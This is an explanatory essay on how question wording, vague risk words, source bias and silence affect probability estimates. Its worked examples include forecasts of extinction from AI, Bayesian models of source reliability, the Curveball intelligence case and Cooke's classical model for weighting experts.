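Psychologists call it "unpacking" when someone splits *A* into named sub-cases. The sub-cases together have at least as much support as *A* had on its own, and usually more, because each name brings to mind something the general description did not.

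In one experiment, students estimated that 58% of American deaths were from natural causes. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53% when the question listed accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. Fewer than one in ten American deaths has an unnatural cause, so in this case the more detailed question raised an estimate that was already too high.

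A similar pattern appears among AI researchers. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, using several wordings of a question about extinction. One version asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another version asked other respondents only about such an outcome resulting from human failure to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. An outcome with one specified cause cannot be more probable than the same outcome from any cause, so the extra detail probably raised the answers. However, medians in such surveys tend to fall on round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move one from 5% to 10%.

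Leaving causes out has the opposite effect. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car fails to start. Rasmussen's team used the same kind of diagram for reactors. The tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and one for all other problems. People assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced car mechanics also failed to allow for most of what was missing.

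The wording of a question may affect the answer partly because people start by giving each listed option an equal probability and then adjust too little. Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed this to explain their finding that estimates drift towards an even division among whatever options the questioner lists, an effect known as partition dependence. Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

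This bias can greatly distort estimates for rare events. Suppose a person would put the probability of extinction at 0.1% if she saw no list of outcomes. With a list, her stated probability is 95% of that belief plus 5% of the equal share, which is 100% divided by the number of outcomes listed. If she chooses between "extinction" and "no extinction", the equal share is 50% and she says 2.6%. If extinction is one of ten outcomes, the equal share is 10% and she says 0.6%. Her own belief contributes less than a tenth of a percentage point to either answer. For an event she thought 40% likely, the same bias with two options would add only half a percentage point.

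### Words such as "remote"

Experts who dislike false precision often use words instead of numbers, but readers take the same words to mean quite different probabilities. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners told President Kennedy that it had a "fair chance" of success. According to *Value of Precision* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017), General David Gray meant that the chances were not too good, but Kennedy thought they were favourable.

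People who agree on a phrase can disagree about its meaning. In 1951 American intelligence analysts described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Official definitions of "remote" conflict. The American intelligence agencies' analytic standard defines it as a probability of 1% to 5%. In its guidance on certifying airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration uses it for failures with a probability between about one in 100,000 and one in 10 million per flight hour. The lowest intelligence figure is a thousand times the highest aviation figure, although the first is for a whole event and the second is for a single hour of flight. An intelligence analyst and an engineer could agree that a theft is a remote possibility but mean very different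 probabilities.

To measure how vague categories affect accuracy, Friedman and his co-authors also rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into coarser categories like those analysts use. The rounded forecasts were less accurate. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped most with very small probabilities, such as the difference between 5% and 2%. This is good evidence for putting numbers beside words, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell one in a million from one in a billion.

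### The spread of extinction forecasts

Individual experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI cover almost the whole scale. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun at "a confident 0%". LeCun himself said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity, which makes the probability very small but not zero.

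The tournament forecasts show the same spread in a larger group. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted them to annual risks and left out zeros. The 95th percentile was then 489,000 times the 5th for AI extinction and 5,760 times the 5th for nuclear extinction. Over the whole period to 2100, the median forecast for AI extinction was about 1%, but the 5th and 95th percentiles were about one in a million and 37%.

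Five of the 157 forecasts of extinction from any cause were exactly zero, as were seven of the 163 for extinction from AI and ten of the 161 for extinction from nuclear war. Most of the zeros came from superforecasters, including all five for extinction from any cause and six of the seven for AI. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. Grilo supposes that these forecasters meant "astronomically low", and he excluded the zeros from his averages because a single zero makes some kinds of average zero. The lowest forecast above zero for AI extinction was about one in 100 billion. The difference between that forecast and a zero may have more to do with how many decimal places people were willing to type than with what they believed.

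Rodriguez raised with Karger the pessimistic possibility that the variation in these numbers reflects how people handle small probabilities and has little to do with their arguments. The tournament gives some reason to doubt this, because the specialists' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', even though both groups answered in the same format. The format could explain that gap only if it distorted the two groups' answers differently.

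The scope of a question can affect the answer as much as its format. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI, and they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of at least half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing, the answers were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was about how soon a disaster would happen and how complete it would be, rather than whether AI is dangerous.

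Respondents may also picture a milder event than the one in the question. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, which means 99.99994% of the population would have died. Grilo suspected that many forecasters were thinking of losses of 99% to 99.99%, and suggested asking about the levels in between.

### Better questions

The institute has explored comparison with known risks more than any other remedy. Karger demonstrated it on Rodriguez by asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she moved to one in 70,000. He said the answer was around one in 50,000. The comparison helped her, but Karger did not know whether it would help people on average. A list of comparisons can also pull answers down to its lowest entry, as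 the extinction survey shows. Each comparison also has to specify the event and the time period, because being struck by lightning this year is a different risk from dying from lightning at some point in one's life.

Ranking risks before rating them makes the task easier. Morris proposes that forecasters say only whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison value. In the test that Wright and colleagues describe, life insurance underwriters did better than students only at comparing causes of death. The public survey also supports ranking, since AI's share of the total risk was similar in both forms. But a ranking doesn't give the absolute probability. Someone who is sure that AI accounts for half the total risk still has to decide whether the total is 5% or 1 in 15 million.

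A logarithmic scale at least gives small probabilities some room. On a ten-centimetre line from 0 to 1, a probability of 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre from the end. Medical experts who marked such a line for a study of a rare cancer were uncomfortable with it, and seemed to space their marks for looks, according to *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013). Picturing 100 patients did not help much, because few such patients exist. *The Improbability Scale* proposes to state minus the base-10 logarithm of the probability, so that each extra point means a tenfold smaller chance:

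| Event or estimate | Probability | Improbability |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, specialists | 3% | 1.5 |
| AI extinction by 2100, public, as a percentage | 2% | 1.7 |
| Major Shuttle failure on the next launch, from experience | 0.5% | 2.3 |
| AI extinction by 2100, superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.4 |
| Being struck by lightning within a year | 1 in 250,000 | 5.4 |
| AI extinction by 2100, public, as "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | 7.5 |

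The logarithmic scale shows that the public's two answers are further apart than those of the specialists and superforecasters are from each other. It is better for reporting small numbers, but people may not judge them any better on it. Every scale has a middle that may attract the undecided. On a percentage line the middle is 50%, and on a logarithmic line from certainty to one in a billion it is about one in 30,000. Pinsent suggests that respondents first choose an order of magnitude and then narrow it down, but this has the same weakness, because the list of magnitudes may also influence their answers.

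Karger thinks researchers can partly answer this by asking about risks whose true size is known, such as death by lightning or a falling fridge, in several ways and seeing which gives the most accurate answers. In 2024 his colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a large experiment like this, and some methods were doing better than others, though only a few hundred people had taken part so far. Karger called the general lack of evidence "a gaping hole in research". Even a clear result might not apply to risks without a base rate. Karger proposes intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning kills a random person 50 years from now, where a base rate exists but is less relevant.

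Until such results arrive, the most defensible practice is to ask in two formats and publish both answers. This has not been shown to make forecasts more accurate, but it does measure how much the answer depends on the format, provided that the organisers randomly assign people to formats and keep the examples the same. If experts say 3% in one format and 1 in 40 in the other, the format has made little difference. If they say 3% and 1 in 100,000, anyone who uses the 3% in a cost estimate should know that the same experts would have given a figure 3,000 times smaller in the other format.

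## How much should an interested or unsourced claim move an estimate?

An interested source may still be telling the truth, so a listener has to decide how much weight to give its claim. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, built a model for calculating that weight. They developed it for scientific instruments, but other researchers have since applied it to witnesses, scientists and informants.

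### Reliability and motive

Suppose a listener gives a probability *r* that a source is reliable. In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source pays no attention to the truth and makes the claim with probability *a*, whether it is true or false. If the claim is true, the listener will hear it with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. If it is false, only an unreliable source would make it, so the probability is (1 − *r*)*a*. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

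likelihood ratio = [*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [(1 − *r*)*a*]

The source's motive affects *a*, the chance that an unreliable source would make the claim whether or not it is true. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 1% chance that thieves have copied a restaurant chain's customer records, and then hears someone say that they have. She gives the speaker a 50% chance of being reliable. If the speaker manages a rival chain, he benefits from the claim and might well make it regardless, so she sets *a* at 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and her estimate rises to about 2%. If the speaker is another diner with nothing to gain, she might set *a* at 0.1, which gives a ratio of 11 and an estimate of 10%. If the speaker is the chain's own manager, the claim would drive away his customers, so she sets *a* at 0.02. The ratio is then 51 and the estimate about 34%.

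Even after the manager's admission, a theft is less likely than not. In 10,000 such cases there would be 100 thefts, and the manager would report 51 of them. He would also report a theft in 99 of the 9,900 cases without one, perhaps because he had misread a computer log.

The table shows how the customer's estimate depends on both inputs, starting from 1% each time.

| Chance that the source is reliable (*r*) | Claim serves the source (*a* = 0.8) | No stake (*a* = 0.1) | Claim costs the source (*a* = 0.02) |
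|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 6% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 10% | 34% |
| 90% | 11% | 48% | 82% |

A rival the customer trusts at 90% moves her estimate about as far as a stranger she trusts at 50%. So a motive to make a claim weakens it, but makes it worthless only if the listener is certain that the source is unreliable.

The listener should also revise their trust in the source after hearing the claim. By Bayes' rule, the customer's 50% trust falls to about 1% for the rival, 9% for the diner and 33% for the manager, because an unlikely claim is more often a sign of an unreliable source than of an unlikely event. Trust rises only if the listener already thought the claim more probable than *a*. The formula already accounts for this loss of trust, so a listener who lowers their trust because the claim is surprising and then applies the formula counts the surprise twice.

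Sources often report something that only suggests the conclusion, such as a stranger near the office computers. Bovens and Hartmann account for this by adding two probabilities, that of the reported fact if the conclusion is true and that of the same fact if the conclusion is false. In their example, all the starting values are 50%, and the reported fact is 75% likely if the conclusion is true and 25% likely if it is false. The report then raises the probability of the conclusion from 50% to 62.5%, whereas a direct report of the conclusion from the same source would have raised it to 75%.

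### Sponsors and statements against interest

Few interested sources ignore the truth completely. Landes and Osimani (2020), in *On the Assessed Strength of Agents’ Bias*, adapted the model to sponsorship bias. Their biased scientist is more likely than an unbiased one to report that a drug works, whether or not it does, but sometimes reports against the sponsor's interest.

Suppose an unbiased scientist reports success for 90% of drugs that work and 10% of those that do not, while a biased one reports success for 99% and 60%. A favourable report multiplies the odds that the drug works by 9 if it comes from the unbiased scientist, but by only 1.65 if it comes from the biased one. An unfavourable report divides the odds by 9 if it comes from the unbiased scientist and by 40 if it comes from the biased one, because the biased scientist hardly ever reports failure for a drug that works.

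Landes and Osimani conclude that reports against the sponsor's interest carry extra weight. Whether they do depends on how rarely the biased scientist reports unfavourably on a drug that works. If she reports success for 95% of working drugs instead of 99%, her unfavourable report divides the odds that the drug works by only 8, slightly less than the unbiased scientist's report does. A statement against interest is therefore strong evidence when the person making it would almost never do so by mistake, and the listener has to judge whether that is the case.

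Repeated statements against interest can also restore trust in a source. Suppose a listener thinks a company scientist has a 90% chance of being biased, and that an unbiased scientist is nine times as likely as a biased one to give an unfavourable report. After one such report the probability of bias is 50%, and after two it is 10%. If two scientists at different companies give one unfavourable report each, each still has a 50% chance of being biased, so the chance that both are biased is 25%. The listener should be more confident that the scientist who gave two reports is unbiased (90%) than that at least one of the two scientists who gave one each is unbiased (75%), a result that Landes and Osimani admit is surprising at first.

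Medicine offers some data on how much sponsorship matters. *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* cites a 2003 review in which trials with a conflict of interest were four times as likely to produce positive outcomes. A 2017 review found that such trials were only 1.32 times as likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment works, and 1.87 times as likely to report favourable results on its harms. The difference persists after researchers adjust for trial size and quality.

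These figures don't show how far a reader should discount a sponsored trial. Companies can afford larger and better-designed trials, and some reviews found that sponsored trials were of higher quality. *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* therefore opposes a blanket discount, which would mark down a good trial merely for being sponsored. In the formula, sponsorship can raise both *r* and *a*. For example, a well-equipped sponsor with *r* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.8 gives a likelihood ratio of 6, compared with 5 for a poorly equipped independent team with *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.25.

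### Claims without a named source

If nobody knows who made a claim, the listener has to consider everyone who might have. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rumour about the restaurant chain comes from a careful insider with *r* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.1, and an 80% chance that it comes from a gossip who knows nothing and would spread it half the time. If the claim is true, the probability of hearing it is 0.2 × 0.91 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.582. If it is false, the probability is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.402. The likelihood ratio is only 1.45, which raises a 1% estimate to 1.4%.

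If the customer learned that the insider was the source, the ratio would be 91 and her estimate would rise to 48%. When she doesn't know the source, the ratio stays close to 1, because nearly all the false rumours she might hear would come from the gossip. The one-in-five chance that the insider started the rumour therefore doesn't justify giving it a fifth of the weight she would give the insider's word. A rumour is weaker evidence when more people might have started it. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of inventing it, the customer will almost certainly hear it whether or not it is true.

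Rumours also lose information as people pass them on. *From Unreliable Sources*, a critique of how intelligence services handle human informants, recommends tracing a report back through each person who relayed it and multiplying their reliabilities. If someone with a reliability of 0.9 passes on a report from someone with a reliability of 0.5, the combined reliability is 0.45. After four people with a reliability of 0.7 each, it is 0.24, and with *a* at 0.1 the likelihood ratio falls to about 4. The listener can't do this calculation for an unsourced claim, which may have passed through any number of people.

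### Repeated reports

Independent reports can quickly overcome a low prior. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.1, each report multiplies the odds by 11, so two raise a 1% estimate to 55% and three raise it to 93%. *From Unreliable Sources* gives an extreme example in which two people who say they are only guessing name the same seven-digit code. The chance of a coincidence is one in ten million, so they have almost certainly drawn on the same information. But that information might be something other than the code, such as a taxi company's phone number that they both remember, and an analyst has to exclude explanations like this before trusting the match.

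Suppose instead that five newspapers print the claim, but all of them took it from one person and would have printed whatever he said. Seeing five reports is then exactly as likely as his making the claim, whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio therefore stays at 11, and the estimate should go no higher than 10%. A reader who treated the five reports as independent would multiply the odds by 11 five times, or by about 160,000 in all, and become almost certain.

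Reports that share an origin count as roughly one piece of evidence, though they can add something because the people who repeat a claim may check it first. If a newspaper would print every true claim but reject half of the false ones, its report doubles the odds that the claim is true. A reader who can't find out what the newspaper checked has little reason to count its report as additional evidence.

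Two matching readings from one instrument can be stronger evidence than one reading from each of two instruments. In the model of Bovens and Hartmann, an unreliable instrument produces each reading at random, so two matching readings suggest that the instrument is working. If each instrument has a 30% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one reads positive 10% of the time, two positive readings from one instrument multiply the odds by 44, while one from each of two instruments multiplies them by only 28. This doesn't apply to a person with a motive to lie, because a liar will usually repeat his story, so the second telling adds almost nothing.

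### When silence is evidence

A company's silence about thefts is also evidence, and Bayes' rule applies to it in the same way. Suppose companies detect half of all thefts and disclose 40% of those they detect. The public then hears about 20% of thefts, and the other 80% are followed by silence. A company that has had no theft is always silent, so the likelihood ratio of silence is 0.8. Silence therefore lowers a 10% estimate that a theft has occurred only to about 8%. If companies detected 95% of thefts and disclosed 95% of those, silence would lower the estimate to about 1%.

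Silence should sometimes raise the estimate. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who may hide facts about his product but cannot misreport them. Suppose ten people are selling cars with honest inspection scores from 1 to 10, and buyers know that every seller has a score. If nobody showed a score, buyers would pay for an average car, with a score of 5.5. The owner of the best car therefore shows hers. The average of the remaining nine is 5, so the seller with a 9 shows his, and so on. In the end buyers assume that anyone who hides a score has the worst car.

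This "extreme skepticism", as Milgrom calls it, is right only if the seller loses nothing by disclosing and buyers can tell when the seller is withholding something. Neither condition holds for data theft. Disclosure can bring lawsuits, drive customers away and alert the thief to an investigation. Outsiders also can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a theft or doesn't know about it, since it may not. And a company that has had no theft can't prove that nobody copied a file, so it has nothing like an inspection score to show.

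Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, explains how the first of these failures helps a sender with bad news, who can stay silent and pass for someone with nothing to disclose. Suppose 10% of companies have a serious weakness, and half of all companies have had an audit that would show it. Those with a clean audit publish it and the rest say nothing. All the weak companies and half of the sound ones are then silent, so a company's silence raises the probability that it has a weakness from 10% to 18%. If only a tenth of companies had been audited, silence would raise it to just 11%. If every company had been audited, only the weak ones would be silent, so the probability would be 100%.

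Grubb adds that informed senders may try to build a reputation for reticence, sometimes by withholding good news as well as bad. An agency that never comments reveals nothing by declining to comment on a theft. Silence is much stronger evidence when it comes from a company that normally speaks. Suppose a company publishes 95% of its clean audits and 10% of its bad ones. If it publishes nothing this year, the likelihood ratio for a bad audit is 0.9/0.05, or 18, which raises a 10% estimate to 67%.

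When disclosure laws heavily penalize companies for hiding bad news, investors expect to hear it and can take silence as a mildly good sign rather than a bad one. But a company hiding a theft can easily stay silent too, so silence is reassuring only to the extent that the company can detect a theft and the regulator can catch companies that conceal one.

### Grading sources in practice

Intelligence services rarely use formulas like these. Many use the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. An officer gives the source a letter, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, and the information a number, from 1 for confirmed by other sources to 5 for improbable. An F or a 6 means the officer cannot judge. NATO's rules require officers to choose the letter and the number independently.

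In practice the two grades tend to match, as in A1, B2 or C3. *From Unreliable Sources* repeats a report that most sources receive a B2, which sounds favourable without committing the officer to much. It also objects that the code never combines the two grades. On its reading, the letter gives the source's reliability and the number gives the information's prior probability, and an analyst must combine them to work out how probable the claim is now. The number also conflates how plausible the information was beforehand with whether other sources have since confirmed it.

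The code also lacks a separate grade for *a*, the chance that the source would make this claim even if it were false. An informant who has been right about troop movements for years might earn an A and keep it when he reports that his personal enemy is a traitor.

In two experiments published in 2025, researchers showed combinations of grades, such as A5 and E1, to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Participants rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with those grades would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Both groups gave higher ratings when the letter or the number was better. The analysts thought E1 information was more likely to be accurate than A5 information, which is sensible because a 1 means other sources have confirmed it. But both groups rated A5 information as more trustworthy.

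An earlier experiment had suggested that analysts judge more consistently when the letter and number agree. In the 2025 experiments, participants were instead most consistent when the two grades differed moderately, and the researchers concluded that the earlier result probably came from how consistency was scored. Analysts and the public performed similarly, although 62% of the analysts and 13% of the public already knew the scales. Participants saw grades without any accompanying intelligence, and the experiments measured the consistency of their judgments, not the accuracy.

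Another common aid is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists the possible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, marks how well each item fits each explanation, and adds up the inconsistencies. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH on 227 Canadian graduates, who judged whether graffiti was by a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check and two informants with Admiralty grades.

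Participants first said what probability they attached to each grade and to words such as "likely". The researchers could then use Bayes' rule to work out what each person should have concluded from those numbers. Participants who used ACH did no better than those who used no method. Both groups changed their minds too little, gave different answers to cases with the same structure, and gave probabilities for the two explanations that added up to more than 100%.

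Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) may be especially unhelpful with repeated reports. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which people using it treated two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. They were even more likely to count the evidence twice when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Brief training seems more promising. In another of Mandel's experiments, only 53% of intelligence analysts consistently chose the explanation they had rated more probable. After a short lesson in Bayesian reasoning with diagrams of case counts, 83% did.

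### Surprising claims and trust

People follow one of the model's rules without training. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues gave people ordinary or surprising claims from different sources. In one example, either a clinical nurse or a drug addict recommended either plenty of fluids or Valium for a severe cough. Participants gave more weight to claims from reliable sources and trusted a source less after it made a surprising claim.

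Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) then added more sources in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*. In the model, if *r* and *a* are both 50% and the claim starts at 30%, trust in the first source falls to 37.5% after it asserts the claim. Trust rises to 53% if a second independent source agrees, and to 61% if a third does. Participants' trust also fell and then rose as more sources agreed. Their trust fell again when they learned that the sources had a common background, such as the same poor school.

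*From Unreliable Sources* rejects raising trust in a source because others agree with it. An adversary can plant several false reports that make one another look more reliable. This is a good objection when nobody has checked whether the sources are independent. But when they are, their agreement on an unlikely claim is hard to explain unless at least some of them are reliable, so ignoring it would waste information.

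Some listeners go further and treat a distrusted source's claim as evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who says one car is better than another, leading the buyer to conclude that it is worse. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, a claim can never lower the probability that it is true, because even an unreliable source is no more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. To infer the opposite, a listener needs a reason to think the source is more likely to make the claim when it is false, such as knowing that the dealer earns more on his worst cars. If two political camps each infer the opposite of what the other says without such a reason, their views will move further apart regardless of the evidence.

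### Curveball

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. Nearly all their information about the factories came from one man, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. He had sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had worked on the programme. Karvetski and Mandel count his invented claims among the significant evidence behind the invasion of Iraq in 2003. No such factories turned up after the invasion. In 2011 Curveball told the *Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

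An asylum seeker with valuable secrets is more likely to be welcomed, so *a* should have been high from the start. The Germans did not let American officers question him before the war, which made *r* hard to judge. Analysts were impressed by how much he knew about the site where he said the factories operated. But detail should raise trust only if a liar would have had trouble supplying it, and he could have described the site accurately even if he had invented the factories, because he had really worked there.

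Suppose an analyst had started at 20%, since Iraq had hidden an earlier biological weapons programme until 1995. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.8, the same values as for the rival restaurant manager, Curveball's claim would raise this to 36%. An analyst who raised *r* to 0.9 because of the technical detail would reach 75%.

German intelligence passed on so much that the Americans circulated about 100 separate reports, but all of them depended on the honesty of one man, Curveball. Three other sources also mentioned mobile factories. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already concluded in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but the warning did not reach the people who wrote the assessment. If an analyst treated all four sources as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of 2.25, the estimate would rise from 20% to 86%.

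The analysts also explained away evidence against him. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used, and some analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. That was possible, but if an analyst expects to see a wall whether or not the story is true, seeing one is not evidence either way.

*From Unreliable Sources* blames some analysts for believing a trusted source's claim about mobile laboratories without asking how plausible it was. It also says that analysts clung to their prior belief that Iraq had banned weapons, which was reasonable at first because Iraq had used chemical weapons against the Kurds and Iran. Analysts could make both mistakes at once. A high probability that Iraq had some banned weapons did not make it very likely that Iraq was making germs in trucks, but it made the source's claim easier to accept.

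### When the estimator has an interest

Curveball claimed to have seen something, whereas an expert who gives a probability is reporting a judgement. An expert with a stake in the decision may choose the number for its effect. NASA managers may have done this when they estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, and companies that sell security products have a similar reason to publish frightening statistics. A former employee who says he is "90% sure" that spies are inside an AI company may be both reporting what he saw and giving his own estimate.

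*Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models how far interested parties in a trial will stretch their numbers. Both sides have the same evidence, and each proposes an interpretation that implies a sum in damages. The court chooses the interpretation that seems to fit the evidence better. A more extreme proposal wins less often but gains its side more when it does. Both sides would have to propose the best interpretation if the court could judge the fit perfectly, but when it makes errors, they shade their proposals in their own favour.

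If *L* is how well each side's interpretation fits, the plaintiff wins with probability:

*L*(plaintiff)^λ / [*L*(plaintiff)^λ + *L*(defendant)^λ]

The exponent λ measures how well the court can judge. Suppose the defendant offers nothing. If the plaintiff asks for $1 million and her interpretation fits as well as the defendant's, she wins half the time and expects $500,000. If she asks for $3 million, her interpretation fits only half as well. With λ = 1 she wins a third of the time and expects $1 million, so exaggerating raises her expected award. With λ = 3 she wins a ninth of the time and expects about $333,000, which is less than if she had asked for $1 million.

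Froeb and colleagues find that when the two sides in a court case slant their interpretations of the evidence by different amounts, the court's errors favour the side whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely. The bias disappears as evidence accumulates or the court gets better at judging it. Rare disasters are therefore tempting to exaggerate, because evidence is scarce and a reader can hardly tell whether it fits an estimate of 1% better than one of 10%.

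A scoring rule may not be enough to keep an interested expert honest, because the small Brier penalty for saying 10% instead of 1% may be worth accepting to win a contract. Marking down every number from an interested expert may not fix this, because experts who expect the markdown can exaggerate more to offset it, while an honest expert's estimate will end up too low.

Asking the expert for her evidence and judging its likelihood ratio independently is safer than adopting her estimate. Suppose she started at 10%, found evidence with a ratio of 9, and now says 50%. A reader who started at 1% and accepts her evidence should move to about 8%. Adopting her 50% would also mean accepting her starting point, where her interest is hardest to detect. The reader must still ask what evidence she left out, because an interested expert can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention.

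### Are the inputs only guesses?

However, nobody knows *r* or *a*. The customer's 0.5 and 0.8 were guesses, and a formula can make them look more precise than they are. A track record often doesn't help. *From Unreliable Sources* points out that most informants have made too few checkable claims for a meaningful count, and that an adversary can build up an informant's record with true but trivial reports before using him to deliver one important lie.

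But anyone who decides how much to believe a source is already making these guesses, and writing them down at least lets others see them. Suppose two analysts start at 1%, hear the same claim, and move to 2% and 34%. With only those numbers, they can do little but argue about whose judgement is better. If they write down their inputs, they may find that they both set *r* at 0.5 but that one thinks the claim helps the source and the other thinks it hurts him. They can then investigate who pays him and what he stands to lose.

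The analysts can also try a range of values. With *r* between 0.3 and 0.7 and *a* between 0.1 and 0.8, a 1% estimate rises to between 1.5% and 20%. If a precaution is worth taking at 1.5%, they can take it without settling their disagreement. If it is worth taking only above 10%, they need to learn more about the source before they decide.

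## How can experts be tested, weighted and combined when the event itself gives no feedback?

A volcanologist who estimates the chance of a supervolcanic eruption will probably never find out whether she was right. But she also makes judgements about gas emissions and small eruptions, which an analyst can check against measurements. If those judgements are accurate, her supervolcano estimate may deserve more weight than a less accurate colleague's.

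### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, turned this idea into a procedure he named the classical model. According to *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008), the procedure had been used by 2008 on 45 panels with 521 experts, on subjects such as nuclear accidents, dams and volcanoes.

The analyst begins with seed questions, often about ten, whose answers the experts don't know, such as how many small earthquakes a certain station recorded last year. For each question, each expert gives three numbers, called quantiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

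The analyst then counts how many true answers fall in each interval and calculates:

2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)]

*N* is the number of seeds, each *s* is the share of true answers that fell in an interval, and each *p* is the share the expert expected there. The sum in brackets is the relative entropy, which is zero if the shares match and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, the whole expression roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's calibration score is the p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

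Suppose that of ten true answers, 2, 3, 3 and 2 fall in the four intervals. The expert expected only one in the two outer intervals combined, but four fell there. The relative entropy is 0.31, so the test statistic is 20 × 0.31, or about 6.2. The p-value is about 0.10, meaning that a calibrated expert would do at least this poorly about one time in ten. If the counts had been 1, 4, 4 and 1, the p-value would have been 0.83.

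An expert could score well on calibration with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each seed, the analyst sets an overall range that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than one spread evenly over that range (or evenly on a logarithmic scale), averaged over all seeds. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert with quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Halving the width of the expert's range, with quantiles of 45, 50 and 55, raises the score to 1.76.

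An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score, or zero if her calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%. With a cut-off of 0.05, three experts might come out as follows:

| Expert | Width of 90% range | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 84% |
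| Confident | 10 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 16% |
| Very confident | 5 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.38 | 0% |

The very confident expert's information score is twice the cautious expert's, but her calibration score is about 460 times lower. Cooke and Goossens intended calibration to outweigh information, because anyone can get a high information score by giving narrow ranges.

Finally, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions for the question of interest. If the cautious expert gives a 2% chance of more than 100 dam failures and the confident one gives 10%, the combined probability is 3.3%.

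The analyst could instead have searched for the weights that gave the best combined score on the seed questions. Cooke and Goossens tried this and found that the weights didn't reflect how well each expert had done. Their formula is also a proper score when there are many questions, so it rewards experts for stating what they believe.

This protection is weaker when an expert has an interest in the result. A contractor who sells flood barriers can answer all the seed questions honestly, earn a weight of 84%, and then exaggerate the one number that affects his sales. The seed questions test his skill, not whether he will be honest about a question that nobody will check.

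### Do good scores carry over?

The Classical Model rests on the assumption that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the question of interest. In the comparisons summarised in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), equal weights often do well when the aim is a single best estimate, but performance weights better describe the uncertainty around it.

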